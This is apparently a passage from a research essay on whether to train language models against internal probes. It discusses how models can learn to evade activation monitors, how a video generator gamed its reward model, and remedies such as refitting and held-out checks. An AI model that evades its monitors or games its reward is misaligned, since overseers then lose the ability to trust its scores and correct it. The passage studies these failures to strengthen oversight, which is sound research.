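Some researchers think developers should never train on signals from a model's internals. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a 2025 essay, gave this view its best-known name. They argue that a probe is useful as a monitor because training hasn't optimized against it. Once it has, a low score could mean that the model behaves better or that its representation has moved, and a developer can't tell which from the score alone. Training can teach models to escape activation monitors, and the frozen probes are a clear example. A developer who watched only the probe loss would have concluded that the models were safe.

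The argument for training on internals is that ordinary training has the same weakness. Ordinary training rewards answers that look good to a judge, and a capable model may learn to produce those without behaving well elsewhere. Training on internals might make superficial compliance harder. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in a 2026 post that the technique is a reasonable subject for research, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* likewise states that both its benefits and its risks need testing.

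The experiments are good evidence that training on a probe does not always destroy the ability to monitor a model. But they cover only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and at most 50 training steps, so they are weak evidence that the practice is safe for the most capable models. The two sides largely agree that a developer needs some measure of the model's behavior that was not used in training. They disagree about whether such a measure would stay reliable under much stronger optimization.

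### Refitting, limits on change and separate checks

The case for refitting is strong when a fixed constraint has stopped matching a changing model. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests why. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refitting thus adds βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. The formula can't hold for every k, because the gain would grow without limit as k increases. Refitting leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't remove the loss from ordinary random errors.

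Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRe* that refitting can still fail with a video generator. Their reward model scores video quality, not harm, from the generator's latents. When they kept it frozen, the average score it gave rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28. Halfway through, the reward model scored generated videos above real ones.

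Continually refitting the reward model delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In one run, the movement score fell from 84 at step 350 to 17 at step 450. The version that worked added two restrictions and scored 87 at step 600. The generator received no extra reward for scoring above a comparable real video, and it had to keep its latent features close to those of real videos. Su and colleagues also included real videos of both good and poor quality in every refit. Without that comparison, the reward model could learn only to tell real videos from generated ones.

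Refitting a probe also doesn't correct its labels, so a probe that learned to detect alarming words from those labels will learn to do so again. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a model trained together can end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

The evidence for limits on change is more mixed. The frozen probes failed even though training included a KL penalty, and no such penalty protects against heavy-tailed errors. In the video experiment, limits helped when combined with refitting. Miao and colleagues' results suggest that limiting changes in the reward model's latents can work better than limiting changes in the probabilities of answers, at least when GPT-4 judges the answers.

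Separate checks have the best support, because researchers discovered most of these failures through them. The frozen probes' loss looked perfect until a judge read the answers, and the reward for the videos was rising while their movement disappeared. For a constraint on harm, such a check needs cases and labels that were not used in training or refitting, and its results can't be used to choose between versions of the model. A developer who tries 30 versions and keeps the one with the best result has optimized against the check too, and needs new cases to measure how good that version is.
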